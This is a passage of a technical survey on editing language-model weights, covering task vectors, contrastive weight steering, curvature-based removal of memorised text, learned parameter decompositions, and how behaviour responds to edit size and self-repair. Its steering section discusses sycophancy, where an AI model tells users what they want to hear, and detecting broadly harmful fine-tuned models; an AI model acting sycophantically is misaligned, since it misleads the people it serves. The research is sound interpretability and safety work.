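Input-dependent step sizes also make actual half-lives hard to determine from the weights. With a = 1, a step size of 0.01 gives an eigenvalue of 0.99, and a step size of 1 gives 0.37. One token with a step size of 1 therefore erases as much as a hundred tokens with a step size of 0.01. Lu and colleagues' map of the spectrum plots exp(−a), which equals the decay only when every step size is 1.

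The exact prediction holds only for the first edited layer, because that layer's changed output alters the inputs from which later layers compute Δ, B and C. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) distinguishes three spectra in a 370-million-parameter Mamba model: that of A itself, that obtained after the input sets the step sizes, and that of the complete block. Rescaling A gives direct control over only the first. In a hybrid model, attention layers can also retrieve an early token after the state has lost it, so a shorter half-life in the state does not necessarily mean that the whole model loses access to the token sooner.

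## Components taken from fine-tuning, loss curvature or learned decompositions

Singular directions have no built-in function, unlike the decay rates of a state-space layer. They depend only on the values in a single matrix, not on the text the network reads or the predictions it makes. Some researchers therefore take components from the weight changes that fine-tuning produces, others use the sensitivity of the network's loss to different weight directions, and others train a decomposition to split a matrix into parts that can be removed separately.

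### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and called the difference a task vector:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, so one task vector covers every layer. The fine-tuned weights are θ_pre + τ, which makes τ a component of them, and rescaling it gives

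θ′ = θ_pre + ατ

Setting α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 gives the original. A negative α moves the original model away from what the fine-tuning taught. To reduce a behaviour, one can train a copy of the model to show more of it, then subtract the resulting weight change from the original.

Ilharco and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Large. After they fine-tuned the model on toxic online comments, a classifier rated 57% of its texts as toxic. Subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered the share of toxic texts from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same magnitude changed neither figure. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments instead lowered the share only to 1.8% and raised perplexity to 17.2.

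They also made the image–text model CLIP worse at eight classification tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, using a separate task vector for each. In the largest version, average accuracy on these tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector with the same magnitude in each layer also gave 72.9% on ImageNet but left the eight tasks at 60.9%. The forgetting therefore depends on the direction of the edit, while the drop on ImageNet is about what a random edit of the same size would cause.

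Task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, so they interfere little when added together. Models with two of the eight CLIP vectors added kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight added kept 91.2%.

Subtraction can fail when task vectors overlap. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting a plain task vector could not effectively reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to a part that the toxicity vector shares with the vectors for other tasks. Its method compares the toxicity vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only the part unique to toxicity. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

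### Contrastive weight steering

Fine-tuning on examples of a behaviour also teaches a model their format, length and vocabulary. In November 2025, Fierro and Roger proposed a way to cancel these shared changes in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They fine-tune the same model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, and add a multiple k of the difference:

θ′ = θ₀ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

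θ₀ is the original model, and θ₊ and θ₋ are the two fine-tuned versions. A positive k strengthens the behaviour and a negative k weakens it.

Suppose a model had only two weights, one affecting the format of its answers and the other its tendency to flatter. If the two fine-tunes changed these weights by (3, 1) and (3, −1), subtracting only the first task vector would change format three times as much as flattery. The difference between the vectors is (0, 2), so subtracting it would not change format. In practice the cancellation will be imperfect, because the model may learn the same format through different weights in the two training runs.

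Fierro and Roger generated training examples by asking a model to answer simple questions under a system prompt that requested the trait or its opposite. They removed the prompt before fine-tuning so that the model had to learn the trait itself. They trained LoRA updates instead of all the weights.

Their main tests concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They compared weight steering with persona vectors, a form of activation steering that takes its direction from activations on contrasting answers. Persona vectors were surprisingly weak on questions that differed more from the training examples than those used in earlier tests of activation steering. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone.

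Another experiment used problems about greatest common divisors in which the user suggests an answer. The suggestion was always right during training and always wrong in the test, so a model that had learned to agree with the user would fail. Weight steering again counteracted this tendency to agree better than activation steering did.

The results were similar for the trait "evilness". Activation steering transferred less well to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering produced more answers that contradicted the reasoning, although the results depended heavily on the exact question format.

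One possible reason is that a weight edit, unlike a fixed steering vector, changes activations by an amount that depends on the input. Adila and colleagues found that training weight updates and activation steering together outperformed either one alone on real datasets. Fierro and Roger mainly compared one simple way of adding weights with one way of steering activations, so other versions of either might do better.

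They also caution that they measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, and that a fuller assessment would require broader tests of ability. A model can keep choosing the right option while its long answers become less coherent, and this risk grows with stronger steering. The experiments also used fairly simple, controlled tasks.

Weight directions can also help detect a trait. Fierro and Roger measured the cosine similarity between an "evil" direction and the weight changes of models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished these models from controls without requiring any examples of harmful behaviour. This suggests that the direction captures something about how training produces the trait.

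### Loss curvature and memorised text

Fine-tuning requires examples of the behaviour. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) instead ranked components by how much the model's ordinary predictions depend on them, with the aim of stopping a model from reciting training text word for word.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, curvature is very high in some directions, because a small change in the weights can stop the model from reciting the passage correctly. But different passages depend on different directions. If one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages, and another has a curvature of 100 for one passage and 0 for the rest, their averages are 1 and 0.1. The direction that matters most to the memorised passage therefore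 has the lower average. For this reason, Merullo and colleagues remove the components with low average curvature.

They estimate this average with an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, they collect the input activations a and the gradients g of the loss with respect to the output, then average over many tokens:

A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

If the vⱼ are the eigenvectors of A with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the uᵢ are those of G with eigenvalues λᵢ, then

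W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The estimated curvature along each component is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and scales the others by 0. The ranking does not depend on the size of Cᵢⱼ, so the edit can remove a large part of the matrix if the loss is insensitive to it. This decomposition also has many more components than a singular value decomposition, with 4 million for a 1,000 × 4,000 matrix instead of at most 1,000.

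Merullo and colleagues computed the averages for OLMo-2 7B, a language model with publicly available training data, using about 20 million tokens of that data. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. In one test, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48. In the other, they asked it for the last eight tokens of well-known historical quotations.

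| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Remove low-curvature components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Remove small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Balanced Subnet, an earlier method, learns which individual MLP weights to remove, using examples of text to forget and text to keep. It worked on passages like those in its training examples but much less well on the quotations. The curvature edit does not need such examples to choose its components, although Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose the layers and the amount to remove.

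Small error rates can sharply reduce exact matches over 48 tokens. If each token independently had a 93% chance of being right after the edit, only 3% of the passages would match exactly, compared with 56% of the eight-token quotations. The low score on quotations is therefore stronger evidence that the edit disrupts recitation in particular. Near-exact recitation, with at least three quarters of the tokens matching, also fell to 8.8% for passages and 23.8% for quotations.

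Some of the memories remained. When the researchers moved the start of the prompt, the average length of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The edited model could still continue the preamble to the US constitution, though it no longer produced the line that follows "Double, double toil and trouble" in *Macbeth*. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased memories, and they expect that further training would bring some back.

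Removing small singular values worked about as well, which weakens the case that curvature is essential. This edit targeted a different layer (21). Because editing different components in different layers reduced recitation by nearly the same amount, neither result shows where the memorised text is located. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in OLMo-2 1B, where it reduced exact recitation of quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit. The published comparison does not include a random edit of the same size.

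The curvature edit also did better than the singular-value edit in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with random labels on 10% of the images. Both edits reduced the share of randomly labelled images that received their memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model gave the true label for 66.5% of these images after the curvature edit and 58.9% after the singular-value edit. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature edit, but only to 67.8% with the singular-value edit.

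### Effects on facts, arithmetic and reasoning

The curvature edit had uneven side effects in OLMo-2 7B:

| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K, word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
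| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

Arithmetic and factual recall declined most, while scores on most logical reasoning tests changed little. Balanced Subnet raised perplexity slightly more but did much less harm to arithmetic and recall, so a general loss of quality does not explain the pattern. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same solution as the original model, including the final sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 as the answer instead of 260.

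The gains in reasoning are less certain, because a model can give more correct answers on a test without reasoning better. Merullo and colleagues illustrate the gains with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which the original model evaluated incorrectly and the edited model correctly. But the edited model grouped the terms in the wrong order and evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, and these errors happened not to change the final answer.

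The edit did more damage to facts about rarer relations. Accuracy on the largest city in a country barely changed, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. Sharma and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with LASER, where removing weak singular components from late MLPs in GPT-J mostly helped with rare facts. The studies used different models and selected components differently, so their results don't conflict. Together they show that removing seemingly unimportant components has no consistent effect on factual recall.

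Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly each task activates the two ends of the curvature ranking. Memorised text activated the flattest half about 1.6 times as strongly as a test that supplies the relevant fact in the question, and arithmetic also relied relatively heavily on that half. Tasks that activated it more tended to lose more accuracy after the edit. This supports the idea that the edit harms tasks by removing directions they use, but it doesn't show whether arithmetic depends on memorised sums or on a precise general procedure that few texts require. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities.

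Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the same idea with exact curvature instead of the K-FAC approximation. They trained an image classifier on a standard dataset plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. In the first layer, keeping about 45 of the sharpest directions gave nearly full accuracy on real images and less than 30% on the noise. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as more directions were kept, so no cut-off separated them.

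The data used to compute the curvature also mattered. When Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the real images wrong labels, curvature computed from correctly labelled images separated true from memorised labels fairly well. Including the mislabelled images weakened the separation in one late layer and nearly eliminated it when they edited all the layers together. Whether a direction has low curvature therefore depends on the dataset as well as the weights.

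Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. After long training, the models memorised the training rules and became worse at new ones. Removing flat directions from an MLP recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules, but the same edit to an attention layer only made performance worse. They stress that such edits reduce memorisation across many examples at once and cannot make a model forget one chosen example.

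### Training a decomposition

Another approach is to learn the components themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), describes a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, and their directions need not be perpendicular. The aim is for each input to need only a few components, with the rest removable in any combination without changing the output.

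A second network estimates how important each component is for each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the component by a scale factor between g and 1, so a component with g = 1 stays as it is, and one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training penalises both changes in the model's predictions and high importance values. Some scale factors are chosen at random, and others by searching for the most damaging combination. This requirement is stricter than learning one mask for a set of fixed singular directions, because every permitted combination should leave the output nearly unchanged.

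The strictness keeps VPD from missing components that cancel each other. Removing both has no effect, so a single test that removed them together would make them look useless. Removing either one alone would change the output, so VPD should count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components remained in use, of which an average of 205 were needed per token. Running only the components with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The decomposition was not fully robust, because a long enough search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the predictions.

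Given the text "< u , v", the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Removing one MLP component lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model shifted probability to other closing symbols, which suggests that these components help to select the type of bracket.

In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues redirected a component instead of rescaling it. They took one that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would write surprised faces. This worked, but LoRA updates trained on 947 examples achieved the same effect with fewer changes to other predictions. Even with only ten examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the component edit did, though it disturbed text elsewhere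 more. The researchers describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few components used only for emoticons.

### Measuring how localised an edit is

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, scaled the approach to larger models with a method called ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition). It links every weight component to a feature in the model's activations and switches the component on only when that feature is present:

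ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c·x) u_c

Here g_c is 1 or 0, and training makes ŷ match the actual output of the weight matrix. VPD instead evaluates its components by the whole model's final predictions, a less direct signal in a deep network.

To compare the methods, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector using a few features from a large set. They chose a target feature, found the components with the largest estimated effect on it and deleted them from the weights. They then measured

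localisation = change in target features / change in all features

A value of 1 would mean the edit changed only its targets. They also divided localisation by the localisation from deleting the same number of random components from the same decomposition. A ratio above 1 means the chosen components did better than random ones. The table shows results for edits with a single target feature.

| Method | Ratio, GPT-2 small | Ratio, Gemma-2-2B | Ratio, Qwen-3-8B | Localisation, Qwen-3-8B |
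|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 0.053 |
| Adapted transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0.050 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.020 |

The adapted transcoder is a related method that uses the same direction to determine what a component reads and when it is active. VPD did no better than random edits in any of the three models. When several features were targeted at once, the ratio for Qwen-3-8B was 11.1 for ASPD and 0.8 for VPD.

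These ratios make ASPD look more precise than it is. A localisation of 0.053 means that about 95% of the measured change fell on features other than the target. In Qwen, the adapted transcoder reached almost the same localisation but had a much lower ratio, so the difference must come mostly from the random edits, which were less localised for ASPD's components than for the transcoder's. The ratio shows whether choosing components helps within one method, but it is a poor way to compare precision between methods.

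The measure also covers only tokens where the target features are active. During training, a component contributes only when its switch is on, but deleting it subtracts u_c v_cᵀ for every token. An edit could therefore affect other tokens considerably without lowering its score. Cao and colleagues do not report perplexity or task accuracy after these edits, which would help reveal such effects.

VPD's poor result applies to the versions that Cao and colleagues trained, each on a single matrix in a pretrained model. When a language model judged whether components respond to a recognisable pattern, VPD also scored close to chance in Gemma and Qwen, so the decomposition had probably failed before anyone used it for editing. Adding a penalty for mismatches at the matrix's own output improved VPD's interpretability, but for single targets the ratios remained between 0.3 and 1.1. These results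 do not rule out useful edits in the much smaller model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. They deleted one query component and one key component from head 8.6, which helps the model avoid the repeated name in the indirect-object task. This greatly weakened the head's attention to that name. The result is more direct evidence about a mechanism than the localisation scores, but it comes from a single prompt and shows a change in attention, not in the model's answer.

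### What a successful edit says about the original model

Contrastive steering needs only two short fine-tuning runs, one on examples of a behaviour and one on examples of its opposite. The curvature edit used about 20 million tokens of ordinary text, plus some memorised passages to select its settings. Cao and colleagues trained each single-matrix decomposition on 2 billion tokens. By the available measures, using more data did not make the edits more specific. Steering can target a named trait, and a learned decomposition can target a single feature, but neither set of experiments measured side effects broadly. Merullo and colleagues did so for the curvature edit, and found that removing components for one purpose also harmed arithmetic and factual recall.

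The methods also support different conclusions about the original weights. Any matrix D can be called a component of W, since W = (W − D) + D. A successful steering edit therefore shows that the behaviour responds to a change along D, but not that the original model used D to produce it. The curvature components add up to the original matrix, so deleting them removes part of it. But similar results from small singular values in another layer show that recitation can fail for more than one reason.

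VPD's components add up to the matrix W once the remainder is included, and its training tests whether the model can do without them. ASPD's components don't have to add up to W. They only have to reproduce its output when the right ones are switched on, so deleting one may add a new change to W instead of removing an existing part. The edit can still be useful, but its success is weaker evidence that the original network contained that component.

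Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying a learned decomposition to the weight difference produced by fine-tuning. For a sycophancy direction, this could show whether fine-tuning strengthened components that the original model already used or added new ones.

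## How behaviour responds to the size of an edit

Controlling a behaviour requires both finding a direction that changes it and knowing roughly what each scale factor will do. A behaviour is controllable through an edit if raising the factor shifts it the same way on nearly every input, intermediate factors give intermediate behaviour, and the side effects stay tolerable over a usable range of factors.

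*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of steering vectors by the slope of the average response across seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and by the share of inputs whose response moves the wrong way. The slope alone can mislead because it averages over inputs. If steering raises a score by 1 on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average still rises by 0.4.

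Comparisons between edits also need equal side effects, since almost any edit looks strong if its side effects aren't limited. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions at a fixed side-effect budget. One direction comes from a probe, a classifier that predicts a property such as truthfulness from activations. Its cosine similarity with the direction between the two class averages is only 0.25 to 0.46. The probe direction can be applied 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly within the budget, but this does not make up for the poor alignment, so a direction that is good for detecting a property can be poor for controlling it.

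### From the attention score to the output

Attention scores change linearly with α, but softmax makes the attention weights respond nonlinearly. With two tokens, if the first scores g higher than the second, its weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Suppose the component adds 2 to this gap at α = 1 and the two tokens otherwise score equally.

| α | Score gap | Attention weight on the first token | Change from the row above |
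|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0.12 | – |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.38 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | +0.02 |

The gap grows by 2 at every step, but the attention weight levels off. Removing the component lowers the attention weight by 38 percentage points, while doubling the component raises it by only 10.

With three tokens, the weight on one of them can rise and then fall. If the scores are 3, 2α and 3α − 2, the weight on the second token is 0.05, 0.24, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.12 at α = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It falls because the third token's score overtakes the second's. The same thing can happen in the softmax that turns logits into next-token probabilities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts this rise and fall for words related to the target concept and finds it across eleven models. At very high strengths, a few tokens have nearly all the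 probability.

A head's output is linear in its attention weights, but later layers respond nonlinearly to that output. Normalisation alone is enough to make the response nonlinear. Suppose an edit adds a vector of length c at right angles to a stream of length 1, and the next layer divides the sum by its length.

| c | Edited part after normalisation | Rest of the stream after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
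| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

As the edit grows, the edited part approaches a ceiling while everything else shrinks. Strong amplification can therefore damage unrelated behaviour even if the added vector has no overlap with it. Later attention heads and MLPs make the response even less linear.

Smooth control is still possible over a limited range of edit sizes. Damping strong components had graded effects on invented objects in Qwen's image descriptions and on Llama's accuracy on maths problems.

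### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues use a formula that covers both weight edits and steering vectors, and they measured the effects over a wide range of strengths. Their strength m is 0 for the unedited model. When the weight change is a component of the matrix, m equals α − 1.

They separate two effects that ordinary evaluations mix together. Preference is the model's leaning towards a target concept, such as praising a restaurant instead of criticising it. Utility is its ability to produce a valid answer of either kind. For each question they take one answer that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, with probabilities P₊ and P₋, and compute

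preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

If the two answers have probabilities of 2% and 6%, preference is −1.10 and utility is −2.44. An edit that changes the probabilities to 3% and 1% raises preference to 1.10 but lowers utility to −3.18, because the pair's total probability falls from 8% to 4%.

This assumes that preference and utility are independent. It also uses the probability of two particular texts to estimate the probability of valid answers in general, so a model that expressed the concept fluently in other words would score lower on utility.

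Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on a personality questionnaire, on questions about seeking power and on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They compared three kinds of edit: direct changes to an MLP output matrix, LoRA updates to the same matrix, and steering vectors. Preference and utility followed similar curves for all three. Preference rose almost linearly for small m, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near m = 0, fell as m moved away in either direction, and eventually flattened too. A small edit therefore raises preference substantially with little loss of utility, while a large one adds little more preference and loses much more utility.

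Their explanation is that training leaves a model's activations in a limited region, which they call the activation manifold, and that later layers can only interpret activations near it. An edit moves an activation along a line. Moving along the line changes preference, and leaving the region damages everything. They express the damage as a validity factor between 0 and 1, which for positive m is

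D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ

Here m₀ is the point where the line comes closest to the region, L sets how soon validity falls and p sets how steeply. Negative m has its own three constants. The fitted curves are

preference = (km + c)D(m) + b

utility = c′D(m) + b′

where k is the preference gained per unit of strength and the other letters are constants.

These curves fit well, with R², the share of variance explained, above 0.95 for preference in most settings (the lowest was 0.83) and at least 0.96 for utility. But the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and can take many shapes. For large m, it levels off if p is ½, falls back if p is larger, and keeps growing if p is smaller. Xu and colleagues refitted the constants on the test examples, so they did not test whether a curve fitted at some strengths predicts the response at others.

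A good fit also does not show that the explanation is correct. With m₀ = 0 and p = ½, km·D(m) and D(m) are exactly the curves that normalisation produced in the table above, so curves of this shape could appear even if later layers handled unfamiliar activations perfectly. Xu and colleagues infer D(m) from the behaviour. Measuring how far activations move from their usual region would be a more direct test, but they do not do this.

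They also used the trade-off to design a training objective, SPLIT, which keeps both answers probable while increasing preference up to a set margin. For direct weight edits to Gemma, SPLIT raised the AxBench concept score from 0.48 without an edit to 1.85 out of 2, compared with 1.78 for an earlier objective, RePS. A combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency was 1.62 with SPLIT and 1.64 with RePS, so the stronger concept did not make the answers better overall. Across six combinations of model and edit type, SPLIT had the highest concept score in all six and the highest combined score in four. The AxBench test had only 80 examples, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

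*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar limit on strength. It tried steering coefficients from 1 to 20 and had automated judges rate the answers. Expression of the target trait peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout, towards zero. Some style and formatting traits did benefit from stronger steering. The decline in trait expression need not contradict Xu and colleagues' flat preference curve, because the two studies measured different things. Comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers can still reveal a preference after the model has stopped writing sensible text, whereas a judge rating gibberish finds little sign of any trait.

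The unedited model may not always be best. Xu and colleagues saw utility rise slightly after some small edits, and LASER's deletions raised accuracy on some tasks. "Towards Understanding Steering Strength" finds that the loss on general text is lowest at a strength of zero and concludes that steering always hurts overall performance, but that conclusion cannot hold for every weight edit and every measure.

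Xu and colleagues trained their weight changes to produce the behaviour, rather than rescaling components found in the original matrix. Their results suggest what to expect from rescaling, but a particular component may not have the same wide linear range, so the range needs to be measured for each one.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a network can also offset an edit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later layers. Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, then compared the drop in the logit with the direct effect they had removed. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have offset 0.3, which is the self-repair.

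Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, on ordinary text as well as on special prompts. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than compensated for the removal of a head, so the prediction improved. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and identified two contributing causes.

The normalisation before the unembedding partly compensates for removing a head. Removing the head's output usually shortens the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller length amplifies what remains. By a rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Later neurons can also compensate through a process called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.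 A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

When an edit removes some attention heads, others can compensate for much of the loss. GPT-2 small uses three name-mover heads, including head 9.6, in the indirect-object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately.

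A backup head that does nothing until another head fails looks irrelevant in any test that removes one head at a time. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much more each head matters once the name movers are gone. This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

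### Ablation as a dose

Removing a head gives only one point on the curve relating behaviour to edit size. That point cannot show whether a later component becomes active only when the head is removed or was responding to the head all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, set out to measure the rest of the curve. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two MLP neurons were responsible for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. They call these neurons the core.

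They then set the core to a series of values. If its activation is a on one statement and a′ on the partner, the dose λ sets it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

At λ = 1 the core is unchanged, at λ = 0 it has the same value for both statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value it would have for the partner statement. These interventions overwrite activations while the model runs. The weights define the directions in which the activations change, but are not edited themselves.

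At each dose, they measured how much a later direction contributed to the right verdict. To do so, they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, under the same treatment, and recorded the drop E in the margin. A positive E means that the direction supports the verdict and a negative E means that it opposes it. The proposed law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal and γ is the part that does. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay.

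A counterweight in Mistral-7B has an own value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. The law gives contributions of −0.79 at λ = 1, −0.39 at λ = 0 and about 0 at λ = −1. The neuron opposes the verdict in normal operation, and opposes it less as the core's signal is removed. Someone who saw only the change after an ablation might think the neuron had started compensating for the loss. In anti-erasure, which fits the same pattern, a later neuron always subtracts a fixed share of what an earlier component adds.

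Of 81 later directions, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Most of the 68 were single MLP neurons, and nine were singular directions. Ahmad and colleagues describe the 68 as following the law, but a direction needed only a reliable slope to qualify, even if its response wasn't straight.

The better evidence that the response is a straight line in λ comes from doses held out of the fit. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% of the variance in responses at ½ and −½ in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, and 90% in Llama and Qwen. These predictions required separate own values for true and false statements. With a shared own value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average.

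Both doses held back from the fit lie between doses used in it, so any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. A quadratic through the same three points had less than a sixth of the line's squared error, measured relative to the precision of the data. The curvature is therefore real but small, since adding a quadratic term changed the typical slope by only 0.6% to 2.5%. The line is a good approximation between −1 and 1. Beyond −1 the response usually saturates, and only ten of the 68 directions continued to follow their fitted lines. Ahmad and colleagues tested doses as low as −7 but none above 1, so they did not measure the effect of amplifying the core's signal.

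They repeated the test on GPT-2's indirect-object task by changing two of the name-mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, which earlier research had found to suppress copied names, had a γ of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Head 11.10's response was curved but became nearly straight when they also held head 10.7 fixed, through which head 11.10 receives much of the signal. Two known backup heads showed no measurable slope.

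### One explanation or several

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair looks noisy because researchers have not controlled the dose, λ. Setting an activation to zero or to its average gives a different λ for every pair of statements, because λ depends on the pair's two natural values. When those values are close together, even setting the activation to its average can give a large λ, up to 5.1 in either direction in their data. In GPT-2, averaging put λ outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of the pairs at head 9.6, compared with 8% at head 9.9.

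This is a convincing account of some of the noise, but it does not show that self-repair has one cause. Rushing and Nanda studied all kinds of text, while Ahmad and colleagues studied a single word of output in two narrow tasks. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues also chose later directions whose output promotes or suppresses words about truth. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. But removing an activation shortens the residual stream, while replacing it with its partner's value may not, and they acknowledge that normalisation still matters for deletions. They also do not rule out components that are inactive until an ablation switches them on.

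The two accounts of the GPT-2 backups are partly compatible. Five of the seven backups in later layers had negative slopes, but the steepest was only −0.13. A head that opposes the name movers so weakly would look almost dormant in the intact model. The two backups without a measurable slope are better candidates for heads that switch on. However, Gong and colleagues removed three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues changed only two, so the milder intervention might explain the lack of a measurable response.

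### Choosing and interpreting scale factors

A weight edit controls the dose less precisely than these experiments did, because it multiplies an activation instead of setting it. If a component has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the same edit changes the first activation three times as much as the second.

| α | Activations (true, false) | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
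|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | −2 | 2 |

The average dose across the pair always equals α, but the individual doses diverge. Setting α = 0 removes the difference between the statements, which is usually the aim, but it also puts both activations outside the range between the two natural values. The result then reflects both the loss of the signal and the unusual activation level.

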